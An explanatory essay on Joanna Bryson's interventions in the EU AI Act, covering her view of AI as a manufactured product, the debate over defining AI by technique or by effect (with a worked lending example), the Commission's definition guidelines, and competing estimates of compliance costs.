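# Joanna Bryson on the EU AI Act and the definition of AI

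## The AI Act and Bryson's part in the debate over it

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies to organisations that sell or use AI systems in the Union, wherever they have their headquarters, and its duties become stricter as the possible harm grows. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Joanna Bryson, Professor of Ethics and Technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, was sending comments to the Commission and its advisers before a draft existed. She has since argued, often with Meeri Haataja, head of the Finnish AI-governance company Saidot, about how the law should define AI, what compliance would cost, and whether the Act's risk levels, checks and enforcement are sound. On each question, Bryson starts from the view that AI is a manufactured product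 and that the law mostly has to treat it as one.

### What the Act requires

The Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. When an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The system affects the applicants most, but they are neither providers nor deployers.

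The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, which Irina Orssich, head of the Commission's AI policy sector, outlines in Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (2025). A few practices, such as social scoring, are illegal. High-risk systems, such as recruitment software, are legal but must meet requirements on data, documentation, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. With limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, people must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. All other systems, such as spam filters, count as minimal risk and carry no new duties. This last group is by far the largest. Haataja and Bryson, in *Reflections on the EU's AI Act* (2022), cite the estimate in the Commission's impact assessment that roughly 5 to 15 percent of all AI systems are high-risk.

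A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. Either the provider or an outside body carries out this assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A provider that follows a harmonised standard (a European technical standard) is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

### From proposal to law

The Commission drafts EU laws but cannot pass them. The Council, made up of member states' ministers, and the directly elected Parliament each settle on their own version, and the three institutions then negotiate a common text. For the AI Act, the Council reached its position in late 2022, and the Parliament voted on its amendments on 14 June 2023. In *The European Parliament's AI Regulation*, Haataja and Bryson (2023) read the Parliament's text as a deliberately high opening bid for the negotiations.

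The successive drafts mostly added prohibitions. Patricia García Majado, a constitutional lawyer whose chapter in the Trier volume traces the list of banned practices, finds that the Parliament pushed hardest for them. The Commission had proposed banning social scoring only by public authorities, but the final law covers private companies too. Parliament's amendments also added limits on emotion recognition, facial recognition databases and software that predicts whether an individual will commit a crime.

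The 2023 talks also produced separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. All providers of these models have light transparency duties, and providers of the most capable ones must also manage risks. Bryson thinks these concerns "got shoehorned into the Act in the mayhem of 2023". The negotiators reached a deal in December of that year, after a final session that Bryson says lasted 37 hours.

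Under the adopted timetable, the prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Most of the rest was to follow on 2 August 2026, and the rules for AI inside regulated products a year later. The Commission disrupted this timetable in autumn 2025 by announcing that it would revise the Act, which had not yet come fully into force. The Regulatory Review, in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), reported that commentators saw American pressure behind the decision.

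### Bryson's interventions

Bryson came to lawmaking from engineering. In an interview for Carnegie Council's *Is AI Just an Artifact?* (2024), she says she took a first degree in behavioural science, worked as a programmer for five years and then took a master's degree in AI at Edinburgh. She earned a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2001 for work on the systems engineering of real-time, human-like AI.

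Bryson's policy work began in 2010, when two British research funding agencies called a meeting on robot ethics. The participants wrote the Principles of Robotics, five rules that start from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots but place the obligations on the robot's manufacturer, owner or operator. Bryson pressed for a rule against deception, which requires that users can easily tell a robot is a machine. Bryson's later writing on the AI Act repeatedly places responsibility on the maker rather than the machine.

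Bryson wrote the first text she connects with the Act, *A smart bureaucrat's guide to AI regulation* (2019), at the request of Pekka Ala-Pietilä, chair of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The Commission had set up the group in June 2018 to draft ethics guidelines and policy recommendations (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). That December, after speaking on a conference panel, Bryson ran into Ala-Pietilä while another member was complaining to him that the group had too few people who knew how to build AI. He asked her for two pages of bullet points, which she also posted on her blog under that title.

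The guide treats AI as something that people build on purpose, so that people must answer for it. Its practical core is a list of records that developers should keep:

- who changed which line of code, when and why
- where the software libraries and the training data came from
- how the developers trained and tested the system
- what the system perceived and did once it was running

Bryson uses the example of a bank to answer the objection that nobody can explain what happens inside a modern AI system. Auditors ask to see a bank's accounts and do not study its bankers' synapses.

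Bryson writes, in a chapter of the volume by Raue and colleagues, that much of this content influenced the expert group's final document. She had also commented on the group's draft guidelines. The final version of April 2019 drew on more than 500 comments, according to Hughes-Jennett in *New Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

Bryson moved to the Hertie School on 1 February 2020, and that month the Commission published a White Paper setting out its options for an AI law. Her response, *Regulating AI as a pervasive technology* (2020), calls the White Paper "an excellent document" but criticizes it bluntly. She objected that the White Paper still treated AI as something other than software and as necessarily opaque, and that its list of documents developers would have to keep did not mention program code. She advised ending the argument over which products contain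 AI and bringing software in general under the existing law on manufactured products. The response also contains an early complaint about fixed risk categories. The consultation drew over 1,200 responses, according to Stephens Scown's *EU White Paper on AI*. Bryson remembers 1,500, and claims only that several people at the Commission read hers.

Another reader was Michael Schönstein, an official at the German federal labour ministry, who took Bryson to lunch within a week or two of her arrival in Berlin. She writes that he took her documents into the negotiations and that Germany "basically backed my recommendations". Only the Commission was drafting at that stage, so governments could press their views but had no vote. The connection lost its influence after the federal election of September 2021, when digital policy passed to the liberal FDP. Bryson argued with an official there by phone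 for 90 minutes about the definition of AI, and ended up writing an essay for *Wired*.

For the expert group, the White Paper and the German connection, the chapter's evidence of Bryson's influence is her recollection and her own blog posts. Her recollection is not exact. The chapter places the German election in 2020, and names one official behind the 2019 guide where the original post mentions two. CEPS's *EU policymakers* (2023) offers some outside support for the general picture. It praises the way the EU institutions gradually took in advice from stakeholders and experts, but does not settle whose advice counted. Bryson also says that she was amplifying and filtering what others were already saying, which makes her influence harder to trace because a draft that agrees with her agrees with them as well.

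Bryson and Haataja published an estimate of compliance costs in August 2021, followed in March 2022 by *Reflections*, which made eight requests for changes to the Commission's draft. These included fines for public authorities as well as companies, a clear link to data protection law, and realistic demands on training data in place of what they read as a requirement for data "free of bias". They also asked legislators to replace "user", which could mean either the company running a system or the person affected by it, with "deployer". More than half of the article defended the draft, because Bryson and Haataja feared that critics would use its weaknesses to bring down the whole project.

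The Parliament adopted the term "deployer" in 2023, and the final law uses it. The order of events fits Bryson's account of influence, though others may have made the same request. She goes further in the 2025 chapter, where she writes that the Parliament did almost everything she and Haataja had recommended. The two are less satisfied in their 2023 article. They welcome the new term and a right for individuals to complain, but they ask again for a simple, broad definition of AI and object to new duties that they think are not specific to AI.

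Bryson kept writing about the Act until its text was final. In November 2023, *The Last Push* (2023), a set of bullet points addressed in its title to "Sleep Deprived AI Act Negotiators", urged them to require high-risk clearance only for generative models that end up in high-risk systems. Because of the last-minute debate over the Act, she posted the manuscript of *Human Experience and AI Regulation* (2024) in January 2024, before the *Weizenbaum Journal* published it.

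### AI as a manufactured product

The first of the eight requests in *Reflections* was that the law should state explicitly that all AI, and all other software, is a manufactured product under classic product law. Product law makes manufacturers answerable for the safety of what they sell. In the 2025 chapter, Bryson recalls the software industry's usual reply that software is a service, and that nobody can vouch for it as a product because developers build it on libraries (ready-made code from elsewhere) that keep changing.

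Bryson compares this to a bridge-builder who disowns a collapsed bridge because the concrete was bad. The builder is responsible, having chosen the supplier and been able to test the concrete. A software company likewise chooses its libraries, and it can keep to fixed versions and check them. If the product goes on learning after the sale, the company has to make sure it still performs as guaranteed.

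Technology changes faster than the laws that govern it, and the same premise is meant to solve this problem. Bryson explains in *Human Experience and AI Regulation* that product law requires a company to exercise due diligence, avoid known bad practice and emulate the best, and that the sector itself mainly sets these standards. Suppose one maker of hiring software finds a reliable test for a common fault and publishes it. Once the industry regards the test as good practice, a competitor that omits it will struggle to show that it took care, even if the law hasn't been amended. Bryson concludes that companies need not fear a race to the bottom, since a firm that improves its methods can oblige its rivals to follow. The records that the Act requires for high-risk systems serve the same end, because companies can use them to show that they took care and courts can use them to identify those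 that didn't.

This works only if someone enforces the duty, and if everyone in a sector is careless, the standard will be low. Bryson partly allows for this by adding that the sector works out good practice with justice departments. The Act also relies heavily on harmonised standards, which committees have to write and revise, so the updating is less automatic than the description suggests.

As a reading of the Act, the product-law view has a good deal going for it. Conformity assessment and harmonised standards are familiar tools of European product safety law. The Centre for European Reform (2024) points out that where a country already has a product safety authority for a sector, such as toys, the Act presumes that this authority will supervise AI there as well. (It also expects turf wars and a shortage of staff who understand AI.)

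But this view doesn't cover everything in the Act. The prohibitions concern what people may do with AI, however well it is built, and deployers have duties even though they manufacture nothing. Tobias Mahler, a law professor at Oslo who also contributed to the volume by Raue and colleagues, sees the Act's approach to risk as a patchwork of legislative strategies rather than one coherent method. Bryson also tends to conflate two branches of product law. The AI Act mainly concerns safety before and during use, while product liability law covers compensation after harm. A separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive, explicitly states that software is a product for liability purposes, as Bryson herself noted with pleasure in 2025.

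### "Beautifully boring"

If the Act mostly extends ordinary product law to a sector that had escaped it, there is little in it to get excited about. Bryson means it as praise when she calls the Act "beautifully boring" in the 2025 chapter, and her summary of that chapter, *From Definition to Regulation* (2025), describes the Act as "a rock-solid piece of legislation". She finds two other EU laws more interesting.

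The Digital Services Act, which began to take effect in 2023, covers how online services profile people, recommend content and target advertising. Companies have to assess the risks their services create, and regulators then check those assessments. The Digital Markets Act deals with the market power of the largest platforms. Bryson at first doubted that it was necessary, and would have preferred stronger backing for the Commission's existing competition department. She changed her mind because regulators enforce it by negotiating with a company, and can tighten or relax the sanctions as its behaviour changes.

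The ranking follows from Bryson's original concern about the power of companies such as Google and Twitter over what people see and how they communicate. The AI Act does little about that. In the *Weizenbaum Journal* she calls it "almost an afterthought" beside the Digital Services Act and the older data protection law, and says she sometimes thinks its designers meant it as a decoy to draw lobbyists away while the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act went through. She offers no evidence for this, and it is best read as a half-serious aside.

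Bryson credits the AI Act with confirming that digital products are products, ruling out certain uses as incompatible with fundamental rights, and requiring that all AI in the EU be identifiable as AI. Her third claim is too broad. Orssich describes the transparency duty as applying to certain uses, such as chatbots and deepfakes, and most systems have no new obligations.

Bryson describes the Act's reach more narrowly, writing in 2025 that it brings responsibility to "a tiny corner of the software industry", where actions happen without a human intervening. The limits of that corner depend on how the law defines AI.

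## Should the law define AI by technique or by effect?

The Commission's draft of April 2021 defined AI largely by how people build it. An AI system was software that was built with one or more of the techniques in Annex I and could produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by humans. The annex listed three groups of techniques: machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, in which people write down a specialist's knowledge as rules; and statistical, search and optimisation methods.

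The last heading made the definition very wide, because banks and insurers had used statistical models for decades without calling them AI. *AI or More?* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2021) began by discussing how to improve the definition and ended by suggesting that there might be a better way than regulating something so unspecified.

Governments in the Council wanted a narrower definition. In November 2021 the Council's Slovenian presidency circulated a compromise meant to keep traditional software out. It required that a system also infer how to reach its goals through learning, reasoning or modelling. The position the Council settled on a year later went further, dropping Annex I and recognising only machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, so statistics no longer counted in its own right.

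Haataja and Bryson objected to the presidency's compromise in March 2022. They asked legislators to define AI by its applications and to label Annex I as indicative, so that any automated system with similar outcomes would count, whether or not its technique was on the list. They wrote that this was a small change to the text but that the concept behind it was urgent.

### The *Wired* essay

Bryson made the same case to a wider audience in *Europe Is in Danger of Using the Wrong Definition of AI*, which *Wired* published on 2 March 2022. She later wondered how such a short argument had filled 800 words.

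Bryson starts from the purpose of the law, which is to make somebody answer for automated decisions that change people's lives. For that purpose, a system's potential impact matters more than how it works inside. Bryson had made this point to the German official she argued with by phone. He replied that he had studied computer science and knew that machine learning was different from ordinary programming. In the volume by Raue and colleagues, she comments, "True, but not relevant". She would not care if someone had built the system from "clockwork and hamsters". A person who is refused a loan needs enough of an explanation to check that the lender respected their rights.

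Bryson's essay criticized the call to restrict the definition of AI to "complex" machine learning, or to reasoning "ordinarily understood" to be intelligent. She warned that this could leave systems without oversight. If the harm doesn't depend on the technique, a definition limited to certain techniques will leave out some harmful systems.

If the law covers only certain techniques, companies have a reason to choose techniques that avoid it. A firm can avoid a complexity threshold by using plain rules, or a closed list by using a technique nobody thought to include. Haataja and Bryson considered the second outcome worse because it rewards companies for using obscure or novel technology where a well-understood method would do. A broad definition removes both incentives. Bryson adds that a company with a simple system has little to fear from being covered, since it should find it easy to defend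 itself in court against a charge of negligence.

Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition* gives a different account of one passage, in which Bryson also warns against too broad a definition because it "might push companies and governments to use the second-best system. Or third." This is probably a misreading, because a narrow definition could plainly push people from one technique to another, but it is hard to see how one that covers every technique could. The summary later says that Bryson favours "a simple, broad definition", and in 2025 she described the essay's message as "just make the definition general".

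Bryson applied the same reasoning to the duties that come with the label "AI". When the Parliament added environmental requirements and costly impact assessments in 2023, she and Haataja did not dispute the aims, but objected that the additions had little to do with AI in particular. If a company must assess its energy use because its product is AI, a competitor that can call a similar product ordinary software has an advantage. Bryson feared that companies would then avoid the label and get unsafe software into places where it makes decisions about people. In *Reflections*, she and Haataja had already suggested a more thorough solution, requiring proportionate transparency from all software, whatever the technique.

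The argument is a prediction based on incentives, and neither the essay nor the articles written with Haataja describe a company that changed its technique to escape a law. Dropping the word "AI" from a brochure doesn't change a product's legal status, so a company that wants to escape the law has to alter the system itself or persuade the authorities that the definition doesn't cover it.

### One refused loan under four definitions

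Lending is a good test because the Act's list of high-risk uses specifically includes AI systems meant to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026).

Suppose a bank turns down an applicant who moved to the city eight months ago. The bank might be using a rule that an employee wrote into a spreadsheet, which refuses anyone whose debt repayments exceed 40 percent of income or who has lived at their current address for less than a year. Or it might be using a neural network, trained on its past loans, to score applicants, and refusing those who score below a certain value. The network may well have learned the same bias against recent arrivals from the bank's earlier decisions.

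| Definition | Spreadsheet rule | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Commission draft, April 2021 | Doubtful; covered only if the rule counts as an expert system or a statistical method | Covered |
| Presidency compromise, November 2021 | Probably not covered, because the employee, and not the system, worked out how to decide | Covered |
| Definition by effect, as Bryson proposes | Covered | Covered |
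| Act as adopted | Not covered, because a person wrote the whole rule | Covered |

Either way, the applicant has the same interest in knowing why the bank refused. Only a definition by effect treats the two cases alike. Even the Commission's draft, which Bryson preferred to the compromise, doesn't clearly cover the spreadsheet. That is why she and Haataja wanted Annex I to be a list of examples.

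A lender that falls outside the AI Act must still follow data protection law when it handles an applicant's personal data, and DLA Piper notes that financial firms already face stringent rules on the models they use. But some of those rules exist to keep banks solvent, so they offer limited help to someone whose application was wrongly refused.

### Bryson's own definition

Bryson's chapter for Raue and colleagues gives the definition that the essay lacked. She has heard full professors of AI say that nobody can build AI because nobody knows what intelligence is, and she replies that any dictionary has several definitions. She prefers one that goes back to the Victorian naturalist George John Romanes, who in 1882 described intelligence as an animal's capacity to adjust its behaviour to changing conditions. Bryson restates it as the capacity to do the right thing at the right time or, more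 technically, as the computation of action from context. Computation is a physical process that takes time, space and energy, so nothing can know everything, and AI has an environmental impact.

Bryson uses "artificial" to describe something that people have made on purpose. This is the half of the definition that matters legally, because whoever makes a thing intentionally is responsible for it. She concludes that legal and moral agency for a manufactured product must always rest with human adults. People do things with AI, and the AI is never responsible, even as a collaborator.

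The technical wording suits a regulator better than the phrase about doing the right thing, because the law should cover a lending system that does the wrong thing, and such a system still computes an action (refuse) from a context (income, debts, address). Under this definition, the spreadsheet and a thermostat are both AI. Bryson accepts this because she doesn't expect the definition to decide who has duties. In her view, the Act's main purpose is to set out which harms the EU forbids and which applications matter so much to people's lives that product liability becomes important.

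She had also advised the Commission, in an attachment to one of her early comments, not to waste time arguing over definitions. She learnt this lesson as a first-year undergraduate in Chicago, and says the CIA once recommended such arguments for obstructing meetings. By her account, government delegates to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had 12 months to draft AI principles and spent 11 of them arguing about what AI was.

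This advice seems inconsistent with an essay about a definition and a 90-minute phone call on the same subject, but it makes more sense as a warning against looking for the one true meaning of "intelligence". Bryson thinks people should choose the definition that best serves the task at hand. She fought over the AI Act's definition because the Council's choice would have changed whom the law protected.

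### The case for a narrower law

A law that carries heavy fines needs a clear scope, and companies can reasonably ask for that legal certainty. If AI is any computation of action from context, hardly any software is clearly excluded, and every firm has to examine everything it runs to find out which duties apply. Even a thermostat would count as AI, which is a reason to doubt the definition.

The finance industry had a more specific complaint. The European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024), published weeks after the political deal on the Act, asked for existing credit scoring to be protected from disruption. It said credit scores come mostly from traditional techniques such as decision trees and logistic regression. A logistic regression is a formula that gives a weight to each of several facts about an applicant, such as income or missed payments, and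 converts the total into a probability of default. A computer estimates the weights from past cases, but there are usually few enough for a person to read.

Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, argues that such models are deterministic and interpretable, and don't evolve once they are in use. The first and last of these properties do little to distinguish them from a neural network whose weights the bank has fixed after training, which also gives the same applicant the same score every time and doesn't evolve. Interpretability is a real difference, because a lender needs fewer special records to show how it reached a decision if an inspector can read the formula. There is a fair argument for reserving the Act's stricter requirements for systems that even their makers struggle to explain.

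Bryson replies that a broad definition places no burden on most companies, because the heavy duties apply only to high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) confirm that a system can meet the final definition and still have no obligations under the Act. A thermostat maker can therefore accept that its product is AI without changing how it operates.

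This answers the worry about software in general, but not the lenders' complaint, since their use is on the high-risk list. The disagreement there is over whether a readable model deserves the same scrutiny as an unreadable one. Bryson is right that a formula anyone could read is no use to an applicant who never sees it, but a small lender with a two-line spreadsheet rule shouldn't need the same paperwork as a company selling neural networks to half of Europe's banks. Haataja and Bryson accept this and ask for requirements in proportion to the system's risk and scale. A broad definition is much easier to defend if the law's requirements are proportionate in this way.

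### What the Act adopted

Article 3(1) of the final Act defines an AI system without an annex of techniques. The system must be machine-based and able to operate with some autonomy, and it may adapt after deployment. It has objectives, which its developers need not have spelled out, and it "infers" from its input how to produce a result, such as a forecast, text, suggestion or decision. The result must be able to affect the physical or digital world outside the system.

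Most of these elements exclude very little. All software runs on machines, and the word "may" makes adaptation optional. A system can meet the autonomy requirement even if a person supplies every input, as long as it produces the output by itself. The requirement that a system "infers" is therefore mainly what separates AI from other software.

The wording closely follows the OECD's definition as revised in 2023, which Bryson calls "great", so she has little reason to object to the article itself. Techniques appear again in recital 12, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles. It lists machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that enable inference, and it excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission also takes "infers how to generate outputs" to refer to building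 the system, which makes the developer's method relevant again. The Act thus defines AI partly by technique as well as by effect.

### The Commission's guidelines

The Commission published guidelines on the definition late, on 6 February 2025. In *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that Commission departments disagreed about whether the law should cover logistic regression in credit scoring.

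The guidelines place four kinds of system outside the definition:

- Systems for improving mathematical optimisation, such as machine learning that speeds up a physics-based weather simulation or allocates a satellite's bandwidth.
- Basic data processing, such as database filters, sales dashboards and ordinary spreadsheets without AI functions.
- Classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through possible moves with a scoring formula written by its programmers.
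- Simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

Few of these examples would worry anyone, and most have no obvious connection with a high-risk use, but the reasons behind them are harder to defend. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal analysis, finds no clear logic in which systems are included and which are excluded. Early medical expert systems count as AI even though human experts supplied their rules, while the chess program is excluded because it applies predefined rules.

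The guidelines also treat long use of a method as a sign that it is only basic data processing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that a system's age should be irrelevant. Bryson had already heard a similar argument about age on a panel, where a Google employee claimed that only machine learning algorithms less than 12 months old were high-risk. She answered that people had been clicking "like" on pictures of kittens for at least four years before the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica found a dangerous use for such data.

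The exclusions could matter most for logistic regression. The disputed sentence excludes systems used to "accelerate and approximate" established methods, and gives linear and logistic regression as examples of those methods. Taken literally, this covers software that speeds up a regression but doesn't address a regression that scores loan applicants. But according to the next sentence, "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, which seems to apply to regression itself. Data Protection Report said the exclusion could be "hugely impactful" for credit and insurance, but warned that courts and regulators might not follow it.

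ICCL argues that regression remains covered when it helps to make decisions about people, citing a later paragraph that distinguishes between improving a system's computing performance and adjusting its decision-making model. This seems the better reading, because Recital 12 says that inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling", and a regression that estimates its weights from past loans does at least some learning and modelling. Leaseurope, a finance industry group, describes the guidance as reassuring but still open to interpretation.

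The gap Bryson predicted therefore exists for the spreadsheet, which is outside the Act on any reading. Whether it exists for regression depends on whose interpretation prevails. If the lenders are right, the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but excludes the methods that, according to the industry, produce most credit scores.

Her prediction about behaviour is harder to judge. The high-risk rules for lending won't apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Few firms have therefore had reason to switch techniques yet. Firms have lobbied instead, and Leaseurope says that it and other financial groups helped to move the Commission towards a narrower interpretation. Lobbying is also a way to avoid the label, though not one the essay emphasised, and it costs less than rebuilding a system.

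Excluding regression would also encourage lenders to stay with models that people can read. Bryson ought partly to welcome this, since she and Haataja wanted the law to steer companies towards transparent, well-established techniques. But the lenders would also escape the Act's requirements on data, documentation and human oversight, and a regression fitted to biased lending decisions will repeat the bias.

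Companies' practice may end up closer to Bryson's approach than the Act's definition is. Data Protection Report advises companies to ask first whether a tool has a high-risk use, and only then whether it might fall outside the definition. For prohibited practices, it suggests the definitional question may not be worth asking, because other laws would probably cover the same conduct.

Later changes have not settled the matter. The Commission formally adopted its guidelines on the definition on 29 July 2025 without changing the disputed sentences on regression. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the Act, left Article 3(1) unchanged. The first general principle in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is that "the system must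 be an AI system". A lender can therefore still argue that its scoring model is not an AI system and so cannot be high-risk. The guidelines on the definition are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

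## What would compliance cost?

A lender whose scoring model counts as AI has to pay for the records, tests and human oversight that the Act requires. In the summer of 2021, a few months after the Commission published its draft, estimates of the cost for one company ranged from about €6,000 to €400,000. Most of the difference depended on whether the company already had a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.

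### Two sets of official figures

In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (August 2021), Haataja and Bryson examined what the draft would cost individual providers and deployers, and left the effect on the whole economy for later. In the volume by Raue and colleagues, Bryson credits the calculations to Haataja, who had run software companies and advised others. With the costs included, *Reflections* was too long for the newsletter that published it, so Haataja and Bryson posted the costs separately as a preprint.

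They worked from the Commission's impact assessment and a longer study that the Commission had ordered from a team led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank. Their main finding was that readers must distinguish between the two documents, because the Commission took its numbers from the study but left out some categories of cost.

In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of compliance for a hypothetical average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks that each legal requirement would create, priced the work at €32 an hour, and added the cost of outside services and extra staff. The total was €29,277, or 17 percent of the development cost. The Commission attributed only part of this total to the provider.

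| Requirement | Cost in the study | Commission's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Counted |
| Documentation | €4,390 | Counted |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Counted |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Charged to the deployer |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left out, because companies need a working product anyway |

The three items counted add up to €10,780. The Commission then subtracted about a third for work that companies would do even without a law, which left €6,000 to €7,000.

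Haataja and Bryson repeated that figure in their 2022 summary, along with two others. A provider that needs an outside body to assess its system would pay a further €3,000 to €7,500, and a deployer would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. A provider that checks its own system would pay nothing extra for verification, assuming its staff do this as part of development. Haataja and Bryson thought most of these estimates reasonable and in line with their own experience, but warned that costs could become disproportionate if legislators required outside checks for many more systems.

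The study supports that warning, because the €3,000 to €7,500 covers only the outside body's fee for reading the paperwork. Renda and colleagues expected the provider to spend another €10,000 to €30,000 preparing it, although the Commission had probably already counted some of this as documentation costs.

### The €31 billion estimate

Benjamin Mueller, an analyst at the American think tank Center for Data Innovation, had put the cost far higher that July. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), he calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20 percent. His press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the annual cost at €10.9 billion by 2025. In it, he also warned that a small business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one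 high-risk product, about 40 percent of its profits.

CEPS, the think tank behind the Commission's study, objected in September. According to its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), Mueller had probably multiplied the 17 percent by a high forecast of all AI investment in the EU. The highest forecast for 2021 to 2025 was about €182 billion, and 17 percent of that is €31 billion, which matches Mueller's figure.

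But the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed to be a tenth of the total, and the full 17 percent applies only to a company that does none of the required work already. After allowing for both, Renda and colleagues expected compliance to cost the EU €726 million in 2025, or about €1.5 billion including conformity assessments. The larger figure is roughly a seventh of Mueller's for the same year.

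Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10 percent was arbitrary, and that sectors making up as much as 35 percent of the economy were exposed. But the draft listed particular uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covered software that assesses students or decides who is admitted, but not programs that draw up timetables. Even if 35 percent of AI spending were high-risk, Mueller's €31 billion would fall to about €11 billion.

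CEPS accepts that the 10 percent is still only an assumption. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Voss (2022) asked the European Parliament for a substitute assessment, partly because he thought the draft defined high-risk systems too broadly. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warned that the guidelines would cover more AI in regulated products than businesses may have expected. The definition of AI matters too, since a broader one covers more software, as Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) complained in *More Than Meets The AI*.

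### One company's bill

The share of AI systems classified as high-risk determines the cost to the economy, but it makes no difference to a company that already knows its product is high-risk. That company's compliance cost depends far more on its quality management system.

The figures for such systems come largely from Koen Cobbaert, a health-software specialist at Philips, who described to Renda and colleagues a firm with 100 employees that launches a single medical device. From this case, they estimated that a company starting from nothing would pay €193,000 to €330,050, including the first product's assessment, and then €71,400 a year for upkeep. A company that only had to upgrade its system would pay €117,750 to €174,800, with the same upkeep.

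The sums below are for the first year of one high-risk product that an outside body assesses.

| | Has a system (Commission's approach) | Has a system (study) | Has no system (study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000–7,000 | €6,000–7,000 | €6,000–7,000 |
| Quality management and assessment | €3,000–7,500 | €117,750–174,800 | €193,000–330,050 |
| Upkeep | None counted | €71,400 | €71,400 |
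| Total | €9,000–14,500 | €195,150–253,200 | €270,400–408,450 |

The company without a system pays nearly thirty times the Commission's figure. The dispute over how much of the required work firms already do makes little difference by comparison, since replacing the €6,000 to €7,000 with the study's full €29,277 would add about €23,000 to any of these totals.

In the middle column, a company that already has a system still faces a large bill, which is awkward for the Commission. Much of the money goes to audits and a separate information security system. The European Commission priced the audits at €1,000 to €2,000 a day but left them out of its headline figures. The middle column is also too high, because Renda and colleagues include €62,400 in upkeep for one full-time employee's wages, even though they write that a company with a system would be paying for this work anyway. Without those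 wages, the total falls to between €132,750 and €190,800.

Most providers of high-risk systems can assess their own products, so they can also do without outside auditors. Removing the audits and the outside review from the last column leaves a first-year cost of about €193,000 to €294,000 for a company starting from nothing. This is probably the fairest estimate to draw from the study for a firm of that size selling recruitment software.

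Commission staff defended leaving the item out, saying that most companies that make AI already have such a system, so including it would be "misleading" (quoted in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021)). That is plausible for manufacturers of medical devices, whose sector's rules require one, but much less so for a start-up selling software to employers. Renda and colleagues themselves wrote that smaller firms are less likely to have a system in place.

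Mueller applied the €400,000 figure to businesses with up to 50 employees, but it is the maximum for Cobbaert's firm of 100. Renda and colleagues estimated that a firm of 50 without a quality management system would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year, most of it a one-off expense. If €400,000 is 40 percent of a firm's profits, the yearly upkeep of €71,400 is about 7 percent.

A company can also use the same system for later products. Spread over five products, the set-up cost is €36,000 to €58,500 per product. A start-up with one product doesn't get this saving. Renda and colleagues accepted that the expense might deter newcomers from high-risk AI.

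Some of their figures may also be too low. Most of the experts at one of their workshops thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists, and the totals leave out the cost of legal advice and the sales a company loses while it waits for certification.

### If good companies already comply

A Commission official told Tech Monitor that companies have to make their products accurate and robust to sell them, so the law adds little to that cost. Mueller replied that "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place". The official answered that fundamental rights and safety "cannot be left to the good will of companies and other actors".

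Mueller is right that the Commission can't assume companies already do the work when it counts the costs, then assume they don't when it counts the benefits. But the market rewards some kinds of care more than others. A bank will notice if its scoring model fails to predict who repays, because it loses money. It may never notice that the model wrongly turns down people who have recently moved, and those people didn't buy the software. So a law can change what careless companies do even if it costs careful ones little.

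Bryson recalls that the Commission thought compliance should cost a well-run company nothing, and she thinks this view may have come from her own advice on record-keeping. She and Haataja wrote in 2022 that the Act would push some organisations into risk management that was "long overdue". On that view, much of the cost of a new system is for work that companies should already have done. That is a fair judgement of what companies owe the public, but a start-up still has to pay for the work.

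Mueller suggested that the Commission reimburse companies for their quality management systems if it believed they would cost nothing. The Commission pointed instead to its support measures for new companies. One of these was the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product under an authority's supervision. Haataja and Bryson thought it would help start-ups working on public-interest AI but few other small firms. They thought the others would gain more from "technological compliance tools".

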